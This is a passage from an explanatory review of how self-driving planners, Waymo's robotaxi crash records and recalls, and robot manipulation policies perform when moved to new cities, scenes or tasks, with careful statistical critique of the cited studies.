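The other 18 backbones are self-supervised, meaning they learn from images without labels. I-JEPA predicts the representation of hidden parts of an image, while MAE reconstructs their pixels. DINOv2 learns to give similar representations to different views of the same image. Naeinian and colleagues used versions pretrained on ImageNet and also pretrained smaller ones on nuScenes images, some square and some wide. They trained the planner with each backbone both frozen (kept fixed) and fine-tuned (adjusted along with the rest of the network).

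These four show how misleading a ratio can be on its own. Path errors are in metres, and the ratios compare with home.

| Backbone | Boston to Boston | Boston to Singapore | Ratio | Singapore to Singapore | Singapore to Boston | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, supervised | 0.60 | 5.86 | 9.77 | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| I-JEPA, ImageNet, frozen | 0.60 | 5.87 | 9.78 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
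| I-JEPA, nuScenes, wide images, frozen | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 2.50 | 3.50 | 1.40 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet, fine-tuned | 2.38 | 3.50 | 1.47 | 3.69 | 3.80 | 1.03 |

The DINOv2 planner trained in Singapore has an error of 3.69 m there and 3.80 m in Boston, a ratio of 1.03. The ratio is low because the planner already performs badly in Singapore, where its error is over four times that of the supervised planner. The supervised planner has a higher ratio, 1.28, but its error in Boston is only 1.11 m.

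After training in Boston, the I-JEPA planner with a ratio of 1.20 has an error of 0.95 m in Singapore, close to the 0.87 m of a supervised planner trained in Singapore. Its collision rate is 0.49%, lower than the supervised planner's 0.58%. It seems to have learned something that carries over. But when Naeinian and colleagues trained the same design in Singapore, its error was 2.50 m in Singapore and 3.50 m in Boston. The design did better in Singapore after training in Boston than after training in Singapore, which is strange and suggests that the training is unstable. Each figure comes from a single training run, so we cannot tell how much of the difference was luck.

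There are other reasons for caution:

- **Pretraining data.** Naeinian and colleagues describe the pretraining images as nuScenes driving sequences, which cover both cities. If they didn't remove the test city, the backbone had already seen Singapore's streets, though without any example of how to drive there.
- **Conflicting tables.** The paper's supplement gives this planner's Boston error as 1.38 m instead of 0.79 m, which would make the ratio 0.69. It also lists some Boston-to-Singapore results as Boston-to-Boston ones, so some rows may be in the wrong place. The figures for the supervised backbone agree in both tables.
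- **Image shape.** With square images and the same kind of pretraining, the frozen I-JEPA planner had an error of 4.05 m in Singapore. The benefit therefore depends on a detail that has no obvious connection to moving between cities.

On Naeinian and colleagues' ordinary mixed-city test, every planner with a DINOv2 backbone did worse than the supervised one, as did all but one with an MAE backbone. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a later driving paper, therefore makes too broad a claim when it cites their work as evidence that self-supervised pretraining improves end-to-end driving.

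In Singapore, 15 of the 19 Boston-trained planners in the table had errors between 3.5 m and 4.1 m, although their errors in Boston ranged from about 0.6 m to 2.4 m. The paper doesn't discuss this pattern. These planners may fall back on much the same typical path when they can't interpret the scene. Comparing them with a planner that always continues straight at its current speed would help test this. If this explanation is right, the supervised planner, with an error of 5.86 m, does worse than it would by ignoring the scene, because it still responds to the scene but does so wrongly.

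### A transfer matrix for four cities

Naeinian and colleagues ran a second set of tests on NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded driving from Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They call these tests closed-loop, but NAVSIM's developers call their method pseudo-simulation, and it falls somewhere between the open-loop and closed-loop tests described earlier.

NAVSIM's score has five parts: avoiding collisions that are the car's fault (NC), staying on the drivable area (DAC), keeping a safe time to collision (TTC), comfort (C) and making progress along the route (EP). The formula is

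score = NC × DAC × (5 × (EP + TTC) + 2 × C) / 12.

If every part is 1, the score is 1, or 100%. A planner that drives safely and comfortably but makes 60% of the possible progress gets (5 × 1.6 + 2)/12, or 83%. If NC or DAC is zero, the whole score is zero.

The planner here is TransFuser, which combines camera images with lidar. With a supervised backbone, it got these scores:

| Trained in | Hours of training data | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
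|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 72.7 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 12.1 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.7 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 5.8 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four | 100.3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

The Boston planner's score falls from 73.3 at home to 41.5 in Singapore, but a planner trained in Singapore scores only 41.0 there. The Boston planner therefore does no worse in Singapore than the local one, and the Las Vegas planner does 4.3 points better than the local one. The Singapore planner scores higher in all three American cities than it does at home.

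Singapore is a hard test for every planner in the table, but its test set is small, with 13 scenes and 1.09 hours of driving. Las Vegas also has more than 12 times as much training data as Singapore, so comparing the planners trained in those two cities mixes the effect of the city with the effect of having more examples. Separating the two effects would require training each planner on the same number of hours.

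Naeinian and colleagues average each planner's scores in the three cities it was not trained on. By this measure, Boston is the best training city with 56.8, ahead of Las Vegas with 55.8. But of these two planners, only the Boston one has an average that includes Las Vegas, where every planner gets its highest or second-highest score. The Las Vegas planner scores higher in both Pittsburgh and Singapore, which neither planner was trained on, so the ranking by average is misleading about which one performs better in new cities.

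Training a planner on all four cities raises its score to 59.9 in Singapore and 75.7 in Pittsburgh, far above the local planners' scores. This is a good argument for collecting data from many cities, but it doesn't show how well the planner would do in a fifth city.

Self-supervised backbones helped less consistently here than in the open-loop tests. The gains were clearest in a version of TransFuser without lidar, where an MAE backbone pretrained on nuScenes raised the average score in unseen cities by about 3 to 5 points. Naeinian and colleagues again trained each planner only once.

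### Detection, mapping and planning from Singapore to Boston

*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CityTransfer-Bench, which trains driving systems on nuScenes recordings from Singapore and tests them on recordings from Boston. It covers object detection, segmentation (labelling the ground around the car as seen from above) and planning, with a different network for each.

The CityGen paper compares training on Singapore alone with training on both Singapore and Boston. It also tests its own method, which generates artificial images in the style of Boston while keeping the lanes and vehicles from existing driving samples.

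| Measure in Boston | Trained on both cities | Trained on Singapore | Singapore plus CityGen images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection precision | 16.45 | 10.18 | 13.06 |
| Segmentation overlap | 76.01 | 43.47 | 50.84 |
| Path error | 0.871 m | 1.045 m | 0.984 m |
| Collision rate | 0.373% | 0.442% | 0.350% |

Without Boston data, detection precision is 38% lower and segmentation overlap 43% lower, but path error is only 20% higher. The planner, UniAD, is a different network from LAW, but its error of 1.045 m is close to the 1.11 m that Naeinian and colleagues found for the same move. This makes it more believable that moving from Singapore to Boston increases path error fairly little, at least for some planners.

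Qian and colleagues did not report how the Singapore-trained systems did in Singapore, so their figures don't give a generalisation gap in the usual sense. The system trained on both cities also had more than twice as much data, 28,130 samples compared with 12,435. If the test includes every Boston scene, as the description of the benchmark implies, that system had trained on some of the test scenes. Either the extra data or this overlap would exaggerate how much worse systems do when Boston is left out of their training.

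CityGen's results give some idea of how much of the loss comes from appearance. Training on its images recovers 46% of the difference in detection precision but only 23% of the difference in segmentation overlap. Some of that improvement could come from extra training on generated images of any kind. When Qian and colleagues generated images from descriptions of Singapore instead, detection precision fell from 13.06 to 11.24, so Boston's appearance does seem to matter for detection. Because the method needs unlabelled video from Boston, testing the improved systems there is no longer purely zero-shot.

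### Adapting a planner after the move

*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) is a method meant to make planners less dependent on the places where they trained. It stores a set of recorded paths, each paired with a learned description of the kind of situation it suits. For a new scene, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts a path from the most similar stored situations and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. The main planner learns to match these predictions, so it doesn't need the extra model when driving.

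The conference slides for *RoCA* (2026) report a test of moving from Bench2Drive, a simulated benchmark, to the real recordings in nuScenes. With no training on the real recordings, a planner called ORION had a path error of 0.98 m, and RoCA reduced this to 0.68 m. Even without RoCA, ORION's error was far lower than the 5.86 m of the supervised planner that moved from Boston to Singapore, although a simulator differs from a real street in many obvious ways. The comparison is loose because the planners are different, but it suggests that people can't judge how much worse a planner will do after a move by how different the two places look to them.

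The slides also describe a move from Boston to Singapore in which the planner trained further on Singapore recordings. Ordinary further training gave an error of 0.55 m and a collision rate of 0.12%, while RoCA gave 0.49 m and 0.09%. These are good results for Singapore, but they measure adaptation, so comparing them with the zero-shot figures can't show which planner generalises better.

### Unfamiliar towns in a simulator

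A simulator lets researchers change the roads while keeping everything else the same. *Dreaming Across Towns* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2026) used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with several artificial towns. Driving agents were trained in two towns and tested in two others, with the same clear weather and no other traffic. The agents learned by trial and error, using a reward, instead of imitating human drivers. The tests were closed-loop and measured whether the agents reached the goal.

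Khanzada and Kwon also used only success in the training towns to choose which saved version of each agent to test. Training produces many such versions, and choosing the one that did best in a test town would have been a way of training on that town.

The standard agent reached the goal in 5.3% of attempts in Town03 and 33.4% in Town04. Randomly altering the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the training images raised these figures to 29.5% and 80.0%, even though the weather never changed. Khanzada and Kwon's method did best, reaching the goal in 36.6% of attempts in Town03 and 85.6% in Town04. It trains the agent to predict the content of future camera images and discourages it from encoding which training town it is in. Each figure is an average over five training runs, and the 95% confidence interval for their method in Town03 is 30.5% to 42.7%.

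They don't report success rates in the training towns, so nobody can calculate how much the agents lost by moving. The results for individual routes are more informative. The figures are the percentage of successful attempts on each of the six routes in a town:

| Agent | Town | Route 0 | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Route 4 | Route 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Town03 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 1 |
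| Standard | Town04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Altered images | Town03 | 98 | 74 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered images | Town04 | 96 | 96 | 0 | 92 | 100 | 98 |

The standard agent's 33.4% success rate in Town04 is an average over six routes, two of which it always completes and four of which it almost never completes. A different choice of six routes in the same town could have given a very different average.

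Some of the zeros may be due mostly to missing directions rather than unfamiliar roads. The agents aren't told which way the route goes at a junction, so one could drive well and still fail by taking the wrong street.

The study also shows why collisions are a poor measure on their own. One of the experimental agents had no collisions in Town03, but it averaged 0.91 km/h and never reached a goal.

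### Why some moves cost so little

Moving to a new place does not always reduce accuracy by much. An appendix to WILDS, a 2020 collection of distribution-shift tests by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, describes a network trained on driving images from New York to recognise which kinds of object were present. Its accuracy hardly changed on images from California.

The task probably explains part of this. The shift between the two places is a covariate shift, and the network only had to detect whether an object such as a pedestrian was somewhere in the image. In CityTransfer-Bench, the perception systems lost much more performance than the planner did, so it would be wrong to conclude that perception transfers and planning doesn't. The perception systems in that benchmark also had to locate objects around the car, which is harder than detecting that they are present.

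Traffic in New York and California also keeps to the same side, so the move doesn't involve the kind of concept shift that a driver meets in Singapore. The evidence is mixed on whether changing sides explains the large losses. The supervised LAW planner's error rose by only 28% when it moved from left-hand to right-hand traffic. In the NAVSIM matrix, the Boston planner's score drops by nearly 20 points in Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps to the same side as in Boston.

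That last figure also depends on the comparison. The Boston planner does much worse in Pittsburgh than in Boston, but its score of 53.6 there is slightly higher than the 52.9 of the planner trained in Pittsburgh. When two studies disagree about how much location matters, the first thing to check is whether they used the same baseline.

### What two to four cities can establish

Boston and Singapore differ in many ways, and Naeinian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of place from the effects of weather, lighting or season. No analysis of their results could do so, because they compared only one pair of cities.

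NAVSIM's four cities give 12 possible moves, but these share four training sets and four test sets, so they provide far fewer than 12 independent observations. Only Singapore has left-hand traffic, so the effect of traffic side can't be separated from the effects of Singapore's other unusual features, including its small amount of data. Adding London or Tokyo, which also have left-hand traffic, would help more to isolate this effect than adding another American city.

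Khanzada and Kwon's confidence intervals come from repeated training runs, so they measure only how much the result would vary if the same agent were trained again and tested on the same routes. The difference between Town03 and Town04 suggests that results vary much more from town to town.

The nuScenes tests are open-loop, so a difference such as 0.95 m against 0.87 m is weak evidence of which planner would drive better, but an error of 5.86 m is large enough to show that something is badly wrong. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a zero-shot benchmark for closed-loop planners that tests unfamiliar road layouts separately from recovery after a disturbance. This would help show whether a planner fails in a new city because it misreads the roads or because it can't correct its own errors.

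## What do the records of working robotaxis show from city to city?

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, was carrying passengers in driverless cars in 15 American metropolitan areas by November 2026, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its crash records come from closed-loop driving on real streets, unlike any of the planner tests in the previous section. But it is hard to judge generalisation from these records, because crashes are rare and Waymo prepares for each city before removing the human driver.

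### Which crashes count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. In those years the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, made companies report almost any contact, even when one car scraped its underside turning into a parking lot. Human drivers did not report more than half of their 2019 crashes to the police. Comparing the raw counts would therefore make the robotaxis look far worse than they are.

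The researchers started with 1,692 reports from all companies and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They dropped 239 because the incident was not on a public road, was not really a crash, or happened while a human was driving, and two more because they had no usable description. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159. Waymo cars were involved in 89 of these, and in 64 of those the Waymo had no human driver.

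These judgements are subjective, but they broadly agree with how often the reports mention police involvement. The reports mention it in 16% of the crashes that the researchers coded "no", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 68% of those coded "yes". Counting every "maybe" as a "yes" also makes Waymo's record look worse.

Only Waymo published its mileage, so the researchers could not calculate rates for other companies. They also left freeways out of the human data because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them in those years. Freeways accounted for 22% of the human drivers' police-reported crashes.

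| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
| Austin | 0.555 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | −87% to +274% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −75% to −60% |

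The rates are crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues give an interval for the total but not for individual cities, so the city intervals here were calculated from each city's crash count using the exact Poisson method, with the human rate treated as known.

### Two crashes in Austin

Waymo's crash rate in Austin is based on two crashes, too few to show whether its advantage over human drivers disappeared there. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the press release for the study, puts the rate 4% above the human rate. The paper itself gives 3%, and the difference is only rounding.

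Waymo began limited operation in Austin in 2024 and drove 555,000 miles there without a driver that year. Over that distance, about 0.7 crashes would be expected at Waymo's pooled rate of 1.28 per million miles, about 2.3 at the pooled human rate of 4.06, and 1.9 at the rate for Austin's own drivers. One crash more or less would have changed Waymo's Austin rate by 1.8 per million miles, which is more than its pooled rate.

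The Poisson distribution describes how much such counts vary by chance when the underlying risk stays the same. A count of two is compatible, at the 95% level, with an expected number anywhere from 0.24 to 7.22. Dividing by 0.555 million miles gives 0.44 to 13.0 crashes per million miles. Waymo's cars may have been anywhere from 87% less likely to crash than Austin's drivers to nearly four times as likely. That range includes both the 76% reduction in Phoenix and the possibility of no reduction.

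Even a record of no crashes would not have shown that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers in Austin, because a driver who crashes at the city's human rate would get through 555,000 miles without a crash about one time in seven. If Waymo's true rate in Austin were its pooled rate, it would have needed about three million miles to show a difference, and in 2024 it had driven less than a fifth of that. Over three million miles it would have about four crashes, for which the upper limit of the interval is 10.2, just below the 10.4 expected of human drivers.

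More serious crashes are harder to compare because they are rarer. Human drivers in the four cities had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so 1.1 would be expected in 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a driver with the human crash rate would also have none over that distance about a third of the time.

### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. Its measure closest to the IIHS one counts crashes in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo car, regardless of fault.

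Waymo calculates the human crash rate from mileage and police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that drivers don't report. It then gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Waymo rate | 95% interval | Human rate | Difference |
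|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 0.56 | 0.42–0.74 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 0.67 | 0.50–0.87 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 0.86 | 0.66–1.12 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 0.52 | 0.26–0.93 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 0.81 | 0.33–1.67 | 6.44 | −87% |

The crash counts are the published rates multiplied by the miles, and the intervals are exact Poisson intervals for those counts. Waymo uses the same method for its own error bars.

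Austin no longer looks unusual now that the data cover 38 times as many miles there as the IIHS study did. Waymo's cars had about 11 injury crashes in the city, while human drivers would be expected to have 68 over the same distance. This is good evidence that Waymo's cars now have fewer injury crashes per mile than Austin's human drivers. We can't infer the 2024 rate from these figures, because the software and the service area have both changed since then.

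Waymo has a stake in these results, but it publishes the crash identifiers and mileage, so outsiders can redo the calculation. Empty cars can also lower the injury count because they have nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars were unoccupied. This probably explains some of the reduction in injuries but not most of it, because crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

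Serious-injury crashes are still too rare in some cities for a reliable comparison with human drivers. Waymo's page gives a 100% reduction in Atlanta, where it had no such crashes. At the human rate of 0.22 per million miles, a human-level driver would be expected to have 1.9 over the same 8.6 million miles, with a 15% chance of having none. The page also covers only five places, although the company now operates in many more. It leaves out the newest cities, where a drop in performance would be most likely.

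### A percentage depends on the city's human drivers

San Francisco has the smallest reduction of the three larger cities in the IIHS study, at 35%, and the largest of all five cities in Waymo's figures, at 90%. The two comparisons use very different human drivers, and changes in the cars are too small to explain the gap.

Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo's cars then drove mostly within San Francisco. They found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, compared with 6.71 in Waymo's benchmark. Correcting the IIHS rate of 1.27 for unreported crashes would raise it to about 1.87, and much of the remaining difference probably comes from Waymo's focus on the streets its cars use. Comparing Waymo's current rate of 0.67 with 1.87 instead of 6.71 gives a reduction of 64%. This is only a rough illustration, because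 the years and the rules for counting injuries differ. Waymo's choice of area seems fairer, but a result that depends this much on the benchmark is a poor measure of how well the software handles San Francisco.

Police reporting rules differ between states as well. Arizona requires a report for damage above $300, while California and Texas set the threshold at $1,000. Arizona's lower threshold tends to raise the recorded human crash rate in Phoenix, which makes Waymo look better by comparison there.

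Even with a perfect benchmark, Waymo's percentage would improve either when its cars crash less or when local human drivers crash more, because it compares the two crash rates. If one city has twice as many drunk drivers hitting parked cars and lamp posts as another, its human crash rate will be higher, and Waymo's percentage will look better there even if its cars perform the same in both cities.

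Absolute rates avoid this and reverse the order of some cities. In Waymo's table, Phoenix has a lower injury-crash rate than San Francisco (0.56 against 0.67) but a smaller percentage reduction. But absolute rates include all the hazards of the city, some of which have little to do with how the car drives. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 28 happened while the Waymo car was stationary, and the researchers judged that the Waymo car was not the main cause of 54. A robotaxi will have a higher crash rate in a city full of drivers who follow too closely, however well it drives. Waymo's figures also show this, with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers had, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones.

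The IIHS study covers 50 million miles in four cities and includes only ten crashes to which the car contributed, even counting the doubtful cases. That is too few to compare the cities by these crashes alone.

Waymo's absolute injury-crash rates vary from 0.52 to 0.86 across the five cities, while the human benchmarks vary from 1.95 to 6.71. A chi-squared test of whether one rate fits all five cities gives a p-value of about 0.18, so the crash counts are compatible with Waymo's cars having the same rate in each city. This is mildly encouraging for Waymo, but it doesn't show that the rates are equal. The estimate for Los Angeles is about 50% above the one for Phoenix, and the rate in the city with the fewest miles could differ from the rest by a factor of two without the test detecting it.

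### What happens before the driver leaves

Waymo prepares its cars for each city, so none of these crash rates measures zero-shot transfer.

Waymo's test drivers supervise the software on public roads before passengers ride without a driver. Of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 25 happened under this kind of supervision. The cars also use maps, which Waymo can change to keep them off particular roads. When the software has low confidence in what the sensors are detecting, the car can send a request to a remote worker, who gives advice but doesn't steer.

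The service then grows in stages. In San Francisco, Waymo's driverless mileage rose from 70,000 in 2022 to 2.46 million in 2023 and 13.5 million in 2024. In Los Angeles, it rose from 140,000 to 5.03 million in one year. Most of the recorded miles were therefore driven after the software and staff had gained experience in the city.

The crash record also has a selection effect, because it contains only the cities and streets that Waymo has judged ready. Waymo can keep driverless cars out of a place where supervised driving goes badly.

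If Waymo's cars drove less safely in a new city until Waymo fixed the problem, their crash rate should be higher in the early driverless miles. In San Francisco, the rate fell from 2.44 police-reportable crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.41 in 2024. But the 2023 figure is based on just six of the two years' 25 crashes. If the underlying rate had not changed, at least six would have happened in 2023 by chance about 18% of the time. The rate also fell in Phoenix, from 1.53 to 0.96, although Waymo had been carrying the public there since 2020. General software improvements could explain both declines.

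The supervised phase would be closer to a real transfer test, because the software is then driving on the city's streets for the first time. The rate at which test drivers had to take over in the first weeks, compared with the rate for the same software in its home city, would be much more informative than any crash rate. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because Waymo's published mileage covers only driverless operation.

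### School buses in Austin

Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. From late 2025, American regulators began looking into several kinds of failure by Waymo's cars, and news reports often linked them to the city where they happened. A failure is due to the location only if the same software would have handled an equivalent situation elsewhere.

Austin's school district documented 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped school bus. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited these incidents in a letter asking whether Waymo had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested.

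In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release that it had sent to its whole fleet, not only to its cars in Austin. The release, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. A car that had stopped for a bus could then classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. The incident that prompted NHTSA's inquiry took place in Atlanta on 22 September.

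Cameras probably explain part of why most of the known cases came from Austin. School Transportation News reports that the Austin school district had fitted them to all 519 of its buses in 2024. Waymo had also driven about 2.4 times as far in Austin as in Atlanta by June 2026. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations. Given the differences in mileage and detection, Austin's higher count of 19 is not evidence that the city was harder for the software.

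School buses could still cause a true concept shift, because state laws differ on whether drivers must stop for a bus on a four-lane road or a road with a median (Education Week, 2026). But in the failures that led to the recall, the cars had responded to the stopped bus by slowing or stopping, and then moved off too early.

A later case is hard to blame on either the city or the software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, two months after the fix. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before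 the Waymo car did.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened afterwards. That is worrying, but the period after the fix was also much longer than the roughly two months before it. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March, though school holidays covered part of that time.

There may still be a local cause. School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo and the Austin district were working together on tests of the buses' stop-arm lights. If those lights look unusual, covariate shift could explain some of the failures.

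### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The Next Web (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles across all cities, doesn't name the place.

The car had detected the floodwater but responded wrongly, since on faster roads the software might slow down for such water without stopping. Unfamiliar scenery therefore does not explain what happened. A car with the same software would presumably have done the same in a similar flood in Phoenix or Los Angeles.

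Location still affects how often the fault matters, as in the earlier roundabout example. A company could drive for years in a dry city without discovering the fault.

Waymo first responded by using weather limits and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, while it worked on a permanent fix. This shrank the operational design domain so that the cars met fewer floods, but the policy remained as bad at handling them.

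### Closed lanes on freeways

The freeway failures are the clearest evidence that cars can meet unfamiliar conditions in a familiar city. They began in April 2026 in Phoenix, where Waymo has carried the public longest. Six of its cars there drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving and took extra measures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and entered an active work zone.

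In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two causes, which could occur together. The cars sometimes failed to recognise the work zone, and sometimes prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is a perception failure and the second is a planning failure, and neither depends on the city. Waymo updated the software on 3,871 vehicles and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

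Waymo's fix did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. It found that repeated entries into active work zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The DMV also said the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban stays until Waymo demonstrates that its changes work.

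Waymo's good crash figures are compatible with this ban because both the IIHS study and Waymo's own comparison leave out freeways. Waymo also says the recent incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in an injury count even if it covered freeways. For a driving system, a freeway and a city street a mile apart can differ more than two streets in different states. A stretch of freeway can also change overnight when a crew puts out cones.

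California's order applies only within the state, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was sensible because the fault was in software that its cars run in all those cities.

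## How do robot manipulation policies degrade when the scene, the object or the task changes?

Robotaxi records rarely show which difference between two places caused a failure, because the streets, traffic, weather and often the software change together. Researchers who study robot arms can change one thing at a time. For example, they can put every object back in its place, move only the camera and repeat the task.

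A manipulation policy controls a robot arm that picks up, moves or operates objects. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and output movements. Researchers usually start with a model trained on a broad mix of data and train it further on demonstrations of particular tasks. The evaluation is closed-loop: they set up a scene, give the instruction and let the policy act until it completes the task or runs out of time. The success rate is the share of these attempts, or episodes, that succeed. Most tests run in simulators, which can repeat a scene exactly and run thousands of episodes.

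Researchers usually vary the camera position, the lighting, the background, the type of object, the object's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction and the amount of clutter. They also change the task, for example by asking for a different object in the same scene. If they change only one factor and success falls by more than chance would explain, that factor is responsible. Researchers can't isolate a factor this way when they compare driving in Boston and Singapore, because the cities differ in many ways at once.

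### Moving the object or changing the goal

Many policies succeed in more than 95% of episodes on LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark from 2023. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that such scores show little about generalisation. LIBERO tests policies on the same tasks they trained on, and the objects' starting positions differ too little for a person to notice. Zhou and colleagues therefore altered the tasks in five ways.

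In *Leap-VLA*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) list the official results beside those of the policy they built at the carmaker Leapmotor. OpenVLA is an openly available vision-language-action model, and π0 and its successor π0.5 come from the company Physical Intelligence. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over LIBERO's four task groups.

| Policy | New object appearance | New object position | Reworded instruction | New goal | New surroundings |
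|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93.0 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 68.0 |
| π0 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 38.8 |
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 20.8 | 95.8 | 0.8 | 52.8 |
| Leap-VLA | 90.0 | 9.5 | 85.7 | 20.4 | 45.1 |

A policy that replayed memorised movements would produce much of this pattern. The movement would still work if the bowl changed colour or the request was reworded, but it would fail if the bowl or the goal moved. The drop in new surroundings shows that the images do affect the policy's performance, perhaps because it uses them to select which movement to replay.

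Zhou and colleagues also moved objects by increasing distances. Success for OpenVLA and π0 collapsed once the displacement passed 0.2 units, while π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4. In one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of episodes after objects were moved, and the other two never succeeded. Memorisation therefore seems to explain the results well for OpenVLA and π0 but only partly for π0.5. Zhou and colleagues write that policies are severely sensitive to slight rewording of instructions, which is hard to reconcile with official scores of 90.5% to 97.3%.

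Small differences between papers' results on this benchmark are weak evidence that one policy is better than another. Yang and colleagues ran 500 episodes for each group of tasks and type of change, whereas *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) used 200, and both describe their protocol as the official one. With 200 episodes, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

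Practice can extend the range of object positions a policy handles. Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, gave a pretrained policy as little as one demonstration of a new task and then let it practise by trial and error. Practice made the policy more reliable when objects were near their demonstrated positions, and gradually widening the range of starting positions extended the range it could handle. Robustness to visual and language changes largely carried over from pretraining. The policy still had difficulty with arrangements that required a new way of handling the objects.

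### Moving the camera or the arm

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven factors in the same LIBERO tasks and tested ten policies. The last column shows the average of the drops it reports for those policies.

| Factor | What changes | Average fall in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The external camera moves around the scene, moves back or turns | 62 |
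| Starting pose | The arm's joints start at different angles | 60 |
| Image noise | Blur and other distortions | 40 |
| Layout | Extra objects appear, or the target moves | 30 |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 30 |
| Instruction | Longer, indirect or more complicated wording | 25 |
| Background | Walls, tabletop and floor | 23 |

This ranking depends on how large Fei and colleagues made each change, and there is no common scale for comparing a new wall with a new viewpoint. The camera can move up to 75 degrees around the scene or to twice its original distance, which goes beyond the "modest" changes they describe. Turning the camera on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees is a much milder test.

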